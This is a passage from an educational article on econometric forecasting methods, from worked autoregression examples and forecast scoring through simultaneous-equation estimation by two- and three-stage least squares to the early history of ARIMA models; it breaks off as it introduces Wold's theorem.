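# Econometric forecasting from simultaneous equations to error-correction models: how each method works and what it assumes

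## What do forecasting models assume about the data?

Econometric forecasting is the prediction of economic quantities, such as output, inflation or interest rates, from equations whose coefficients economists estimate on past data. Four families of model shaped the subject between the 1940s and the 1990s. In the 1940s and early 1950s the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago, worked out how to estimate systems of simultaneous equations. These were needed because income affects spending while spending also affects income, and a single equation fitted on its own mixes the two effects up. In 1970 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published a book that popularised ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past without any economic theory. The builders of large simultaneous-equation systems had mostly treated the dependence of one quarter on the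 last as a nuisance. Christopher Sims proposed vector autoregressions in 1980. They let every variable depend on the past of all the others, without the theoretical restrictions of the large systems, which Sims thought were not credible. Forecasters who worked with period-to-period changes in trending data avoided false correlations but lost the information about long-run relations in the levels. Error-correction models, which Robert Engle and Clive Granger tied to the idea of cointegration in 1987, dealt with this problem. *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics* (Fuleky) tells the story in roughly this order, but the statistical theory behind ARIMA models and vector autoregressions is older. *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Diebold, 1997) traces it to the 1920s and 1930s and points out that economists busy with Keynesian systems paid it little attention.

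### A worked example

A time series is a set of values of one variable in date order, such as US inflation for every quarter since 1947. A lag is an earlier value of a variable, such as last quarter's. The horizon is how many periods ahead a forecast looks. The shock, or innovation, is the part of the current value that nobody could have predicted from the past.

The simplest useful model that contains all of these is an autoregression, which explains a variable by its own lags. Take one with a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 0.8:

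yₜ = 2 + 0.8 × (yₜ₋₁ − 2) + eₜ

Here y might be inflation in per cent, and e is the shock. On average, four-fifths of any gap between the series and its mean of 2 survives into the next period. If the last value is 5, the gap is 3. The best guess for a future shock is zero, so the forecast for the next period is 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. For the period after that, the forecaster uses 4.4 in place of the unknown value and gets 2 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.92. The forecast h periods ahead is 2 + 0.8ʰ × 3. The gap halves about every three periods, and the forecast drifts back to 2.

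If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.8, the mean drops out of the equation, which becomes yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ. This is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock. If the last value is 5, the forecast is 5 at every horizon, because the series no longer tends to return to a mean.

The two models differ even more in how uncertain their forecasts are. One period ahead, each model's forecast error is a single shock, so the error variance equals the shock variance. Two periods ahead, the autoregression's error is the newest shock plus 0.8 of the one before, and its variance is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 times the shock variance. Each further period adds a smaller term (0.8⁴, then 0.8⁶, and so on), and the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.78 times the shock variance. In the random walk, each shock after the forecast is made counts in full, so the error variance h periods ahead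 is h times the shock variance.

| Horizon | Autoregression: forecast | Autoregression: error variance | Random walk: forecast | Random walk: error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 1.00 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 1.64 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 2.31 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 5 | 8 |
| Very long | 2.00 | 2.78 | 5 | no limit |

(Error variances are multiples of the shock variance.) If the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 95% range eight periods ahead extends about 3.2 either side of the forecast for the autoregression and 5.5 for the random walk. These figures treat the coefficients as known. In practice the coefficients are estimated, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

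### Stationarity, linearity and constancy

The 0.8 autoregression is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and its correlations with its own past do not change over time. Diebold's *Elements of Forecasting* gives the formal conditions: a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on how far apart they are. The random walk is not stationary because its variance grows with every period. Any series with an upward trend or a seasonal pattern is also not stationary, because its mean changes.

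That would rule out most economic data in raw form, but simple transformations often help. Output trends upward, but its growth rate may well be stationary. Differencing, which replaces a series with its period-to-period changes, turns a random walk into pure shocks, which are stationary by construction. Forecasters want stationarity because Herman Wold proved in 1938 that, apart from any perfectly predictable component, a stationary series can always be written as a weighted sum of current and past shocks. A forecaster with a stationary series therefore knows the general form the model should take and only has to find a version with few enough coefficients to estimate.

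The choice of trend can change a forecast substantially. Diebold compares two models using US output per head from 1869 to 1933. One assumes that output fluctuates around a fixed trend line, while the other assumes a trend similar to a random walk, so that every shock shifts the path permanently. In forecasts made in 1933, at the bottom of the Depression, the fixed-trend model had output returning quickly to its old path, and the other had it staying permanently lower. The fixed-trend forecast was distinctly more accurate, but one forecast from such an extreme starting point doesn't show that fixed trends are generally right.

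Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a much broader test on 136 annual series, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries over roughly 150 years. They checked how often the average outcome over the next 10, 25 or 50 years fell inside a range meant to contain it 68% of the time. For variables that looked stationary, such as growth in output per head, a one-lag autoregression did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. At 10 years, half of its success rates lay between 61% and 80%. For variables that did not look stationary, such as interest rates, the random walk did reasonably well. No model did well at 50 years, and no single model suited both groups.

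Sorting series into the two groups is hard. In that study, the median estimate of the autoregressive coefficient was 0.24 for growth in output per head, 0.62 for consumer price inflation, 0.90 for short-term interest rates and 1.00 for long-term rates. With a coefficient of 0.95, the forecast in the worked example would still be about 4 after eight periods, closer to the random walk's 5 than to the mean of 2. Unit-root tests, which test for a coefficient of exactly 1, do not reliably distinguish 1 from values this close to it.

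Linearity is a separate assumption, and the word has two meanings. A model is linear in its variables if its forecast is a weighted sum of observed values, with the same weights whatever their size or sign. It is linear in its parameters if the unknown coefficients enter as simple multipliers, which allows ordinary least squares to estimate them. A regression of spending on the square of income is linear in its parameters but not in income. Some ARIMA models are linear in their variables but not in their parameters. Their forecast is a weighted sum of past values, but the weights are powers of one unknown coefficient, so the computer has to search for the best value step by step. Below, "linear model" means linear in the variables.

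In the example, linearity means that a series returns to its mean at the same rate from 3 points below as from 3 points above. If recessions end faster than booms fade, the model cannot represent the difference, however much data the forecaster has. Wold's theorem guarantees only that no weighted sum of past values can predict the shocks, so a nonlinear rule may still find some pattern in them.

The last assumption is constancy, which means that the coefficients, including the mean, stay the same throughout the sample and the forecast period. Constancy is different from stationarity. A random walk, for example, is non-stationary even though its one coefficient is always 1. Constancy is also the hardest assumption for a forecaster to check, because it concerns the future. If the mean of the example series suddenly dropped from 2 to 0 (a location shift), the old equation would keep pulling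 its forecasts towards 2, and they would be too high on average in every period until someone changed the equation.

### How economists score forecasts

Adding a variable to a least-squares regression never worsens its fit to the data used for estimation, even if the variable is irrelevant. Economists therefore put more trust in out-of-sample tests, which compare models on data not used to specify or fit them. In a typical test, Lunsford and West estimated each model on the first 48 years, made a forecast, then moved forward one year and repeated both steps until the data ended. The estimation sample can either grow each year or stay the same length by dropping its oldest year. These tests are still weaker than a record of forecasts published in advance, because the economist choosing the models already knows roughly what happened.

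The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. It is in the units of the variable, so an RMSE of 2 for inflation means 2 percentage points. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average size as four errors of 2, but their RMSE is 2.65 rather than 2. The mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so a forecast that is consistently too high can have a larger RMSE than one whose errors vary more but average zero.

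An RMSE means little by itself because some series are much harder to forecast than others. Economists therefore divide it by the RMSE of a benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means that the model beat the benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the no-change forecast, which sets the next value equal to the last one. It is the best available forecast for a random walk, and it is surprisingly hard to beat for other series too. Even if the 0.8 autoregression is exactly right and the forecaster knows its coefficients, the ratio one period ahead is 0.95, a gain of 5%. With a coefficient of 0.95 the gain is about 1%, and errors in estimating the coefficients from a few decades of data could easily eliminate it. The gain grows with the horizon (the ratio for the 0.8 case is 0.76 at eight periods), so a comparison at only one horizon can understate or overstate the model's advantage.

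The choice of variable to hold constant in a no-change forecast also matters. Holding the level of output constant predicts zero growth, which is a poor benchmark for a growing economy, whereas holding the growth rate constant predicts that output will keep growing at its latest rate. Small differences between models' scores may be due to chance. The standard check takes the difference between two models' squared errors in each period and tests whether the average difference is zero, allowing for the overlap between errors at longer horizons.

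Statistical agencies also revise their figures. A data vintage is the version of a statistic that was public on a given date. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, follow US output growth for the first quarter of 1977. The first official figure was 5.2% at an annual rate. By August 1979 it was 8.9%, and after a general revision in late 1980 it was 9.6%. Another revision in 1985 cut it to 5.6%, and in 2000 it stood at 5.0%. Such revisions can change a forecast substantially. Using the data public in May 1975, a simple autoregression predicted that output would fall by 3.0% over the following year. The same model predicted a rise of 1.3% when it was run on the figures for the same period as they stood a quarter of a century later.

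In the main test in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) found that a forecasting model was about as accurate with revised data as with the data available at the time. They used a four-lag autoregression to make repeated forecasts of US output growth over four quarters, starting in 1965. The RMSE was 2.38 with the data available at each date and 2.40 with the revised data of August 1999, probably because the model's errors were large compared with the revisions. The choice of which vintage to count as the truth made more difference. The same real-time forecasts had an RMSE of 2.67 against the figures published a year after each forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures before each general revision. Croushore and Stark doubted that the result would hold for every kind of model, and over some five-year stretches the RMSEs of the real-time and revised-data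 forecasts differed by about 0.2. Interest rates are never revised, so the issue does not arise for them, but any claim that a new method forecasts output better deserves suspicion if the test used only the latest vintage. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which grew out of this work, makes the old vintages freely available.

### Forecasts that depend on an assumed policy

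All the forecasts so far have been unconditional, meaning they are the forecaster's best guess at what will happen. A conditional forecast is a guess at what will happen if something else does, for example what inflation will be if the central bank holds its interest rate at 3% for two years. The distinction matters for any regression of one variable on the current value of another, because forecasting next year's spending from next year's income requires a figure for next year's income. The spending forecast is conditional if the forecaster assumes that figure and unconditional if the forecaster predicts it too, perhaps from lagged variables alone. Testing the spending equation with actual income, which is known only later, shows how good the equation is but gives little evidence of how well anyone could have forecast spending at the time.

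Correlations in past data are enough for unconditional forecasts as long as they persist. Diebold argues that conditional forecasts need a structural model, one whose equations describe how households, firms and governments behave. For example, central banks tend to raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and rising inflation often appear together in the data. An economist relying on a purely statistical model could conclude that holding rates down would keep inflation low. To forecast the effect of a policy, the economist has to separate the bank's effect on the economy from its response to the economy.

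In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations for spending or investment describe habits people formed under the old policy, and that those habits will change when the policy does. The coefficients then shift because of the change the forecast is supposed to evaluate. A good record of unconditional forecasts would not rule out this failure of constancy, since that record comes from years when the old policy was in force. Governments and universities routinely used the large Keynesian systems of the 1950s and 1960s for both unconditional forecasts and forecasts of the effects of policy changes.

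## How do two- and three-stage least squares estimate a system of equations for forecasting?

The Keynesian systems consisted of structural equations, each meant to describe the behaviour of one group or market, such as consumers or importers, and accounting identities, which hold by definition. The system determines the endogenous variables, such as consumption and income, while the exogenous variables, such as government spending, come from outside it. Ordinary least squares gives wrong estimates of the structural equations even with unlimited data.

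### Why ordinary least squares fails

The usual illustration is a two-equation system from the work of Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who spent part of the 1940s at the Cowles Commission:

C = a + bY + u

Y = C + I

C is consumption, Y is income, I is investment (exogenous here), and u is a shock to consumption, meaning spending that income does not explain. The coefficient b is the share of each extra unit of income that consumers spend.

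Suppose b is 0.6. Substituting the consumption equation into the identity gives Y = (a + I + u)/0.4. A rise of 4 in investment therefore raises income by 10 and consumption by 6. A shock of 4 to consumption also raises income by 10, but it raises consumption by 10 as well. Least squares fits a single line to both kinds of change, so if I and u vary equally, the slope tends to 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1.

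The cause is that Y contains u. Least squares is consistent, meaning that its estimates close in on the true value as the sample grows, only if the explanatory variable is uncorrelated with the shock. Pollock, in *Consistency and Simultaneous-Equation Bias*, derives the value that the slope tends to in this system:

(b × var I + var u) / (var I + var u)

With no consumption shocks, the slope is 0.6. If investment never changed, all the data would lie on the line C = Y − I, so the slope would be 1 whatever consumers' habits were.

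An error of 0.2 in the slope causes a much larger error in the forecast, because the forecaster has to solve both equations together. With b at 0.8, each unit of investment seems to raise income by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A rise of 10 in investment then seems to raise income by 50 and consumption by 40, when the true increases are 25 and 15.

Regressing on investment solves the problem because investment is independent of u. In a large sample, the regression of C on I has a slope of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the regression of Y on I has a slope of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Dividing the first slope by the second gives 0.6. Economists call this procedure indirect least squares.

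Pollock points out that the slope of 0.8 still gives the best linear guess of consumption for someone who already knows income, even if the Keynesian system is wrong. In the example, the errors of that guess have half the variance of the errors from the true equation, because high income is a sign that the consumption shock was positive. An equation with a badly wrong coefficient can therefore fit the past better than the right one, but forecasters cannot use this advantage because they do not know next year's income.

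### From single equations to systems

Economists first encountered the problem in markets for farm produce and industrial goods. Gilbert and Qin (2005), in *The First Fifty Years of Modern Econometrics*, describe how Henry Moore regressed price on quantity in 1914 and thought he had found a new, upward-sloping type of demand curve. In 1927 Elmer Working explained that market data reflect both supply and demand. In 1928 Philip Wright proposed using an outside factor that shifts only one of the two curves, and in 1930 Jan Tinbergen used indirect least squares on a supply-and-demand model.

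Tinbergen then built the first models of whole economies, one of the Netherlands in 1936 and one of the United States in 1939, the latter for the League of Nations. John Maynard Keynes attacked the American model, partly by arguing that economic observations are neither independent of one another nor drawn from unchanging conditions. Geweke, Horowitz and Pesaran (2006), in *Econometrics*, describe Haavelmo's reply as a case for using more probability theory rather than less. Haavelmo also noticed in 1943 that Tinbergen had fitted his equations one at a time by least squares, although Tinbergen's own theory required them to hold simultaneously.

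The Cowles Commission built a research programme on this insight. The equations would come from economic theory, and statisticians would find efficient ways to estimate them, mainly by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Lawrence Klein built a sixteen-equation model of the United States. In *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States*, Christ revised the model and re-estimated it with data for 1946 and 1947. Few others took up the approach at first. In *The Classical Econometric Model*, Pollock (2008) attributes this to economists' difficulty in absorbing the theory and the weakness of the computers of the time.

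### Identification

Investment could reveal b only because the consumption equation leaves it out. Identification means having enough outside restrictions of this kind to recover the structural equations from the data. A market with two curves makes the logic clearer:

quantity = a₁ + b₁ × price + c₁ × income + u₁ (demand)

quantity = a₂ + b₂ × price + c₂ × rainfall + u₂ (supply)

Rainfall shifts the supply curve but not the demand curve, so prices and quantities from wet and dry years trace out demand. Dufour (2008) solves this model by regressing both quantity and price on income and rainfall. If extra rain raises quantity by 6 and lowers price by 3, the slope of demand is 6/(−3) = −2. The same ratio for income gives the slope of supply. If rainfall did not affect supply, nothing would shift supply alone. The economist could then estimate supply but not demand, however much data on prices,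 quantities and incomes they had.

In 1950 Tjalling Koopmans, Herman Rubin and Roy Leipnik gave the general identification rules for linear systems. Under the order condition, an equation in a system of n equations must leave out at least n − 1 of the system's variables. An equivalent rule, often easier to use, is that the equation must leave out at least as many exogenous variables as it has endogenous variables on its right-hand side. The consumption equation has one endogenous variable on the right (income) and leaves out one exogenous variable (investment), so it meets the condition exactly and is called exactly identified. An equation that leaves out more variables than the condition requires is called over-identified.

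The order condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an equation can satisfy it by omitting a variable that matters nowhere else in the system, and such a variable does not help identify the equation. The rank condition also requires the omitted variables to enter the other equations with nonzero coefficients that are not redundant. Klein explains the idea in *Simultaneous Equation Estimation*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1960s, by saying that an equation is identified if no linear combination of the system's equations has the same form.

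The economist has to assume that rainfall does not affect demand, and the data cannot be used to test this assumption when the demand equation is exactly identified. Large systems need dozens or hundreds of such exclusions, which Sims criticized in 1980.

### Two-stage least squares

When an equation is over-identified, indirect least squares gives more than one estimate of the same coefficient and has no rule for choosing between them. Suppose income is the sum of consumption, investment and government spending, and both investment and government spending are exogenous. The method then gives two estimates of b, one from each exogenous variable, and in a finite sample they will differ, say 0.57 and 0.64.

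Two-stage least squares (2SLS) combines them. Write the equation of interest as

y = Yγ + X₁β + u

Here y is the variable to be explained, Y holds the endogenous variables on the right-hand side, and X₁ holds the exogenous and lagged variables in the equation. Let X hold all the exogenous and lagged variables in the whole system, which economists call predetermined variables. (Henry Mann and Abraham Wald showed in 1943 that lagged values can stand alongside exogenous ones here, at least in large samples.)

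1. Regress each variable in Y on everything in X, and keep the fitted values: Ŷ = X(X′X)⁻¹X′Y.
2. Regress y on Ŷ and X₁ by ordinary least squares. The coefficients are the estimates of γ and β.

The fitted values are combinations of predetermined variables only, so in a large sample they are uncorrelated with u. In the original two-equation system, the first stage gives fitted income as a constant plus 2.5 × I. Consumption rises by 1.5 for each unit of I, so the second stage estimates b as 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the system also includes government spending, fitted income depends on both exogenous variables, and the second stage uses both to give one estimate of b. The second-stage residuals, which use fitted income, do not measure the size of the shocks, so the economist has to put actual income back into the estimated equation and compute û = y − Yγ̂ − X₁β̂.

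The economist can also derive the 2SLS estimates by starting with the structural equation and multiplying it by X′. This gives one equation for each predetermined variable, and in a large sample the shock drops out of all of them. If there are as many of these equations as unknown coefficients, the economist can solve them directly. If there are more, no set of coefficients satisfies them all exactly, and Pollock, in *The Classical Simultaneous-Equation Model and the 2SLS Estimation of a Structural Equation*, shows that the 2SLS estimates are their weighted least-squares solution.

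Henri Theil devised two-stage least squares (2SLS) at the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, where Tinbergen was director, and Robert Basmann reached it independently in 1957. Theil (1953), in *Estimation and Simultaneous Correlation in Complete Equation Systems*, proved that it has the same large-sample precision as limited-information maximum likelihood, the Cowles Commission's method for estimating one equation of a system, with much simpler calculations. Few people could get Theil's mimeographed memorandum, so Radner and Bobkoski (1954) summarised it for readers at Cowles in *Some Recent Work of H. Theil on Estimation in Systems of Simultaneous Equations*. They also reported his finding that the old and new methods belong to one family, whose members differ only in the value of a number, k. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary least squares, setting it to 1 gives 2SLS, and using a value computed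 from the data gives limited-information maximum likelihood.

The weak point of 2SLS in large models is its first stage. Klein notes that the number of predetermined variables was often 30 or more, and that in many systems it exceeded the number of observations. If there are as many variables as observations, the first stage fits perfectly, Ŷ equals Y, and 2SLS becomes ordinary least squares. In a mid-1960s paper on economy-wide models, Franklin Fisher concluded that limited-information methods were usable in their original form only on the most aggregated models. To reduce the number of variables, practitioners chose a subset of the predetermined variables for each equation or condensed them into a few weighted averages (principal components), so the first-stage variables depended on the economist's judgement as well as on the model.

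### Three-stage least squares

2SLS treats each equation separately. But shocks in different equations often occur together. A wave of consumer optimism, for example, may raise both consumption and imports beyond what the equations predict. Zellner and Theil (1962), in *Three-Stage Least Squares*, used these correlations to estimate all the equations jointly:

1. Compute the fitted values Ŷ, as in 2SLS.
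2. Estimate each equation by 2SLS, and compute its residuals û.
3. Estimate the covariance between the shocks of equations i and j as σ̂ᵢⱼ = ûᵢ′ûⱼ/T, where T is the number of observations. Collect these in a matrix Σ̂, and estimate all the coefficients in the system together by generalised least squares, which gives less weight to noisy equations and allows for the correlations between them.

Stack the left-hand variables of all the equations in y, and put the right-hand variables in a matrix Z with one block per equation. With P = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, the formula for the full set of coefficients is

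δ̂ = [Z′(Σ̂⁻¹ ⊗ P)Z]⁻¹ Z′(Σ̂⁻¹ ⊗ P)y

The symbol ⊗ means that each element of Σ̂⁻¹ multiplies a copy of P. The method requires inverting a matrix with one row for each coefficient in the system, which was a serious obstacle for a 30-equation model in 1962.

With two equations, the third stage in effect subtracts (σ₁₂/σ₂₂) times the second equation's shock from the first equation's left-hand variable, then runs 2SLS on what remains. If a one-unit import shock predicts a half-unit consumption shock, subtracting half the import shock leaves less noise in the consumption equation and gives a more precise estimate of b.

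Three-stage least squares (3SLS) gives the same coefficients as 2SLS if the shocks are uncorrelated across equations, because σ₁₂ is then zero and there is nothing to subtract. The two also match if every equation is exactly identified. More generally, Zellner and Theil showed that 3SLS estimates an equation more precisely than 2SLS only if its shocks are correlated with those of other equations, some of which are over-identified.

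The same subtraction can spread mistakes from one equation to another. Suppose the import equation wrongly leaves out tariffs, and its residual is 4 too high after a tariff cut. With a ratio of 0.5, the third stage subtracts 2 too much from consumption in that quarter. If governments tend to cut tariffs when investment is high, the error is systematic and biases b, even though the consumption equation is correct. An error in the consumption equation can affect the import equation in the same way. Under 2SLS, wrongly leaving tariffs out of the import equation would affect only that equation's estimates, not b.

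Economists tested these methods on artificial data. They chose the true coefficients, drew random shocks, generated perhaps 30 observations, estimated the coefficients, and repeated this about 100 times. In Klein's summary of the results for systems of two to four equations, ordinary least squares was clearly biased, although its estimates varied least around their own average. Full-information maximum likelihood, which uses the restrictions on all equations and has the same large-sample precision as 3SLS, was efficient when the model was correct. When the experimenters wrongly set a nonzero coefficient to zero, it did worse than the single-equation methods, and 2SLS did best. Klein therefore saw considerable merit in single-equation methods when an economist lacks the resources to specify the whole economy well.

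These experiments covered a narrow range of cases. Belsley (1974), in *Estimation of Systems of Simultaneous Equations and Computational Specifications of GREMLIN*, reviewed the theoretical and experimental work on small samples and summed it up as "it all depends".

### Turning the estimates into a forecast

Suppose that the estimated consumption equation is C = 10 + 0.5Y + 0.2C₋₁, where C₋₁ is last quarter's consumption, and that income is still C + I. Investment has been 25 for some time, which keeps consumption at 75 and income at 100. The forecaster first has to predict the exogenous variable, and expects investment to rise to 30 and stay there. Setting future shocks to zero and solving the two equations gives

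C = 20 + I + 0.4C₋₁

Y = 20 + 2I + 0.4C₋₁

This is the reduced form, in which each endogenous variable depends only on exogenous and past values. Next quarter's consumption is 20 + 30 + 0.4 × 75 = 80. The forecaster then uses 80 as the lagged value for the following quarter, much as in the earlier autoregression.

| Quarter | Investment (assumed) | Consumption | Income | Consumption, intercept raised by 3 in quarter 1 | Income, intercept raised by 3 in quarter 1 |
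|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 25 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 110 | 86 | 116 |
| 2 | 30 | 82 | 112 | 84.4 | 114.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 82.8 | 112.8 | 83.8 | 113.8 |

Most working models contained products, ratios or logarithms of variables and had no reduced form that anyone could write down. Forecasters solved them by guessing a value and repeatedly putting the result back into the equations. In the example, a first guess of 100 for income gives consumption of 75 and therefore income of 105. Putting 105 back in gives 107.5, then 108.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to the solution, 110. If the equations are nonlinear, this procedure can occasionally settle on a wrong solution.

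The last two columns of the table show the effect of judgement. If a forecaster expects a tax rebate to lift first-quarter spending by 3 more than the equation predicts, they raise the intercept for that quarter from 10 to 13. Consumption then rises by 6, because the extra spending becomes income and leads to more spending. *Introduction and Summary* (Haitovsky, Treyz and Su, 1974), the opening chapter of a study of two American quarterly models, describes such changes as normal practice. For example, a forecaster who expects a dock strike lowers the intercept of the import equation during the strike and raises it afterwards, when importers catch up. Forecasters also adjusted intercepts to allow for revised data and changed slope coefficients when tax laws changed.

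Some adjustments followed a fixed rule. The Wharton model's forecasters sometimes shifted each equation by the average of its last two residuals. Arthur Goldberger had shown in 1962 that if shocks tend to persist, the best forecast of a future shock is not zero. If half of each shock carries over and the latest was 4, the forecaster should add 2 next quarter, then 1, then 0.5. Judgement had a much larger role at the Dutch Central Planning Bureau. P. J. Verdoorn, who worked there, described how experts reacted to a provisional solution and forecasters fed their opinions back into the model until the opinions and the solution were consistent. Forecasts made this way can't be credited to the equations alone.

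Errors in the assumed exogenous variables cause errors in the forecast. If investment turns out to be 25 rather than 30, the income forecast for the first quarter is 10 too high even if every coefficient is exact. Economists call a forecast made with guesses for the exogenous variables *ex ante*, and one made with their actual values *ex post*. Haitovsky and colleagues considered *ex post* accuracy the true test of a model, since a bad guess about government spending, for example, is not an error in the model. They conceded that this test favours models with many exogenous variables.

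### When the reduced form is enough

An economist who only wants an unconditional forecast can skip the structural equations and regress consumption and income directly on investment and lagged consumption. All the regressors are then exogenous or lagged, so simultaneity bias does not arise. Klein notes that least squares consistently estimates this reduced form even when the structural equations are under-identified. If every structural equation is exactly identified, the reduced form derived from 2SLS is identical to the one fitted directly, and so are the forecasts.

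Reduced forms derived from structural estimates differ from those estimated directly by least squares if the structural equations are over-identified. The extra restrictions reduce the number of free coefficients, which makes the derived reduced form more precise in large samples if the restrictions are true. Fisher, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, did not think this advantage was enough to prefer the derived form, because it can have infinite variance in small samples, while the direct least squares form normally does not. In the experiments Klein reviewed, however, full-information estimates gave a better reduced form than direct least squares even when one of the restrictions was false.

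Many large models had more predetermined variables than observations, so nobody could run the direct regression, which is the same as the first stage of 2SLS. Exclusions were the only way to reduce the number of coefficients.

Structure also matters if the forecaster knows that some behaviour is about to change. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that this is the main reason for building structural models. If a new pension scheme lowers b from 0.6 to 0.5 in the two-equation system, the effect of investment on income will fall from 2.5 to 2, and the intercept of the reduced form will change too. A forecaster with the structural equations can change b and solve again, but one with only the reduced form must wait for new data to estimate the new coefficients.

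### Why practitioners went back to least squares

Many practitioners nevertheless estimated their structural equations by ordinary least squares, and Gilbert and Qin describe a general return to least-squares methods after the Cowles Commission's work. One reason was the limited access to software for joint estimation. According to Belsley, regression packages were available everywhere in 1974, but few economists had programs that could estimate large systems jointly.

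Herman Wold also questioned on principle whether models should be simultaneous, since causes come before effects. In a recursive system, variables determine each other in sequence. Farmers, for example, decide how much to plant based on last year's price, and the harvest determines this year's price. If the shocks in different equations are also independent, ordinary least squares is consistent, and with normally distributed shocks it is the same as maximum likelihood. Fisher replied that these assumptions do not generally hold for a whole economy, because nearly everything feeds back on everything else. Data that cover a quarter or a year also combine many rounds of spending and earning.

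Fisher accepted that the size of the bias matters more than its existence. If investment varied 20 times as much as the consumption shock, the least-squares slope in the example would tend to 0.62 rather than 0.6, and the random error from a short sample could easily be larger. But even a moderate bias in the slope grows when the forecaster solves the system. In the artificial experiments, least-squares estimates of single coefficients often looked competitive, but the reduced forms computed from them performed poorly overall. Forecasts come from the reduced form, so the comparison of reduced forms is more relevant. The case for ordinary least squares in forecasting is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, except where the shocks are small or the system is close to recursive.

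### What the estimates assume, and how failures show

**Valid exclusions.** Suppose investment also affects consumption directly, with a coefficient of 0.1, but the economist leaves it out of the consumption equation. The estimate of b then tends to 0.64 instead of 0.6. The mistake does not harm unconditional forecasts, because the estimated effect of investment on income is 1/(1 − 0.636) = 2.75, the correct value. In an exactly identified equation, economists cannot detect the mistake from the data, and it matters only if someone uses b to predict the effect of a change in behaviour. In an over-identified system, a false exclusion can also make the forecasts worse. Economists can test for one there by checking whether the values of b implied by different exogenous variables differ by more than chance would explain.

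**True exogeneity.** If firms invest more when consumers spend freely, investment is correlated with the consumption shock. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.25 moves the 2SLS estimate of b to 0.68 and the estimated effect of investment on income to 3.1. This estimate still forecasts well as long as the correlation persists, but if a government raised investment by decree, the effect would be 2.5. The residuals can't reveal the problem, since 2SLS makes them uncorrelated with investment by construction. Shared trends often cause this kind of correlation. In one set of experiments reviewed by Klein, exogenous variables and shocks had a common time trend, and limited-information maximum likelihood was as biased as ordinary least squares until the experimenters added the trend to the equation as a variable.

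**Linearity in the parameters.** Like ordinary least squares, the formulas require equations that are linear in the parameters. The variables themselves may be logarithms or ratios, and Theil proved that the large-sample formulas can then remain valid. When forecasting with a nonlinear model, however, setting every shock to zero does not give the average outcome. If the shock to the logarithm of consumption has a standard deviation of 0.1, average consumption is about 0.5% above the zero-shock solution. Forecasts that ignore this difference have a small error that keeps the same sign.

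**Serially independent shocks.** A lagged variable counts as predetermined only if today's shock is unrelated to earlier ones. In the quarterly example, suppose half of each shock carries over to the next quarter and investment varies little and at random. The estimated coefficient on lagged consumption in the reduced form then tends to 0.75 instead of 0.4. A permanent rise of 1 in investment would seem to raise consumption by 4 in the long run, when the true figure is about 1.7. Runs of residuals with the same sign are the usual evidence that shocks are correlated over time. When they are, Fisher thought, the choice of first-stage variables matters much more than the choice between 2SLS and its rivals. Lagged endogenous variables are then suspect as first-stage variables.

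The proofs for two- and three-stage least squares (2SLS and 3SLS) assume that the average squares and cross-products of the data settle down to fixed values as the sample grows. Trending series and random walks violate this assumption. A regression on such data can fit closely even though its residuals drift without limit, and the usual standard errors are then unreliable. 2SLS can still work well when the variables are cointegrated.

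Forecasting with the estimated equations assumes that their coefficients stay constant. Suppose a and I are both 20, so that income is 100 when b is 0.6. If b falls to 0.5, income drops to 80, and the old consumption equation overpredicts spending by 8 at that income. A forecaster who sees several such residuals will probably lower the intercept by 8, which corrects the forecast as long as investment stays at 20. But the model still predicts that each extra unit of investment raises income by 2.5 instead of 2, so the errors return when investment changes. Intercept adjustments that keep growing, or that need frequent renewal in the same equation, often mean that a slope has changed. Lucas argued that policy changes would cause such changes in slope.

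## How does an ARIMA model forecast a series from its own past?

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model forecasts a series using only its own past values. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to guess next year's investment or choose which variables to leave out of each equation. The ideas behind the model were developed over more than forty years.

### From sunspots to Box and Jenkins

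In 1927 the British statistician Udny Yule tried to explain why the number of sunspots rises and falls in irregular cycles of about eleven years. He compared the process to a pendulum that boys are pelting with peas. The pendulum keeps swinging, but every hit changes the swings that follow. In Yule's equation, the deviation of the sunspot number from its mean is about 1.34 times last year's deviation, minus 0.66 times the deviation of the year before, plus a shock. The equation produces a cycle although nothing periodic acts on it. If the last two deviations were 30 and then 50, the forecasts for the next four years are 47, 30, 9 and −7.

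Eugen Slutsky, an economist in Moscow, published a related result in the same year. He added up digits from government lottery draws in overlapping groups of ten. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.8 for sums two places apart and reaches zero at ten places. On a graph, the sums rose and fell in long waves that looked much like the business cycles of nineteenth-century Britain. According to Fuleky, this work helped turn economists away from the view that business cycles need a regular cause.

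Yule's model is an autoregression, and Slutsky's is a moving average, a weighted sum of current and past shocks. Under fairly mild conditions, each can be rewritten as the other. The 0.8 autoregression from the earlier example is also a moving average, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on into the past.

### What Wold's theorem does and does not prove

Wold's 1938 theorem extends this kind of rewriting to every stationary series:

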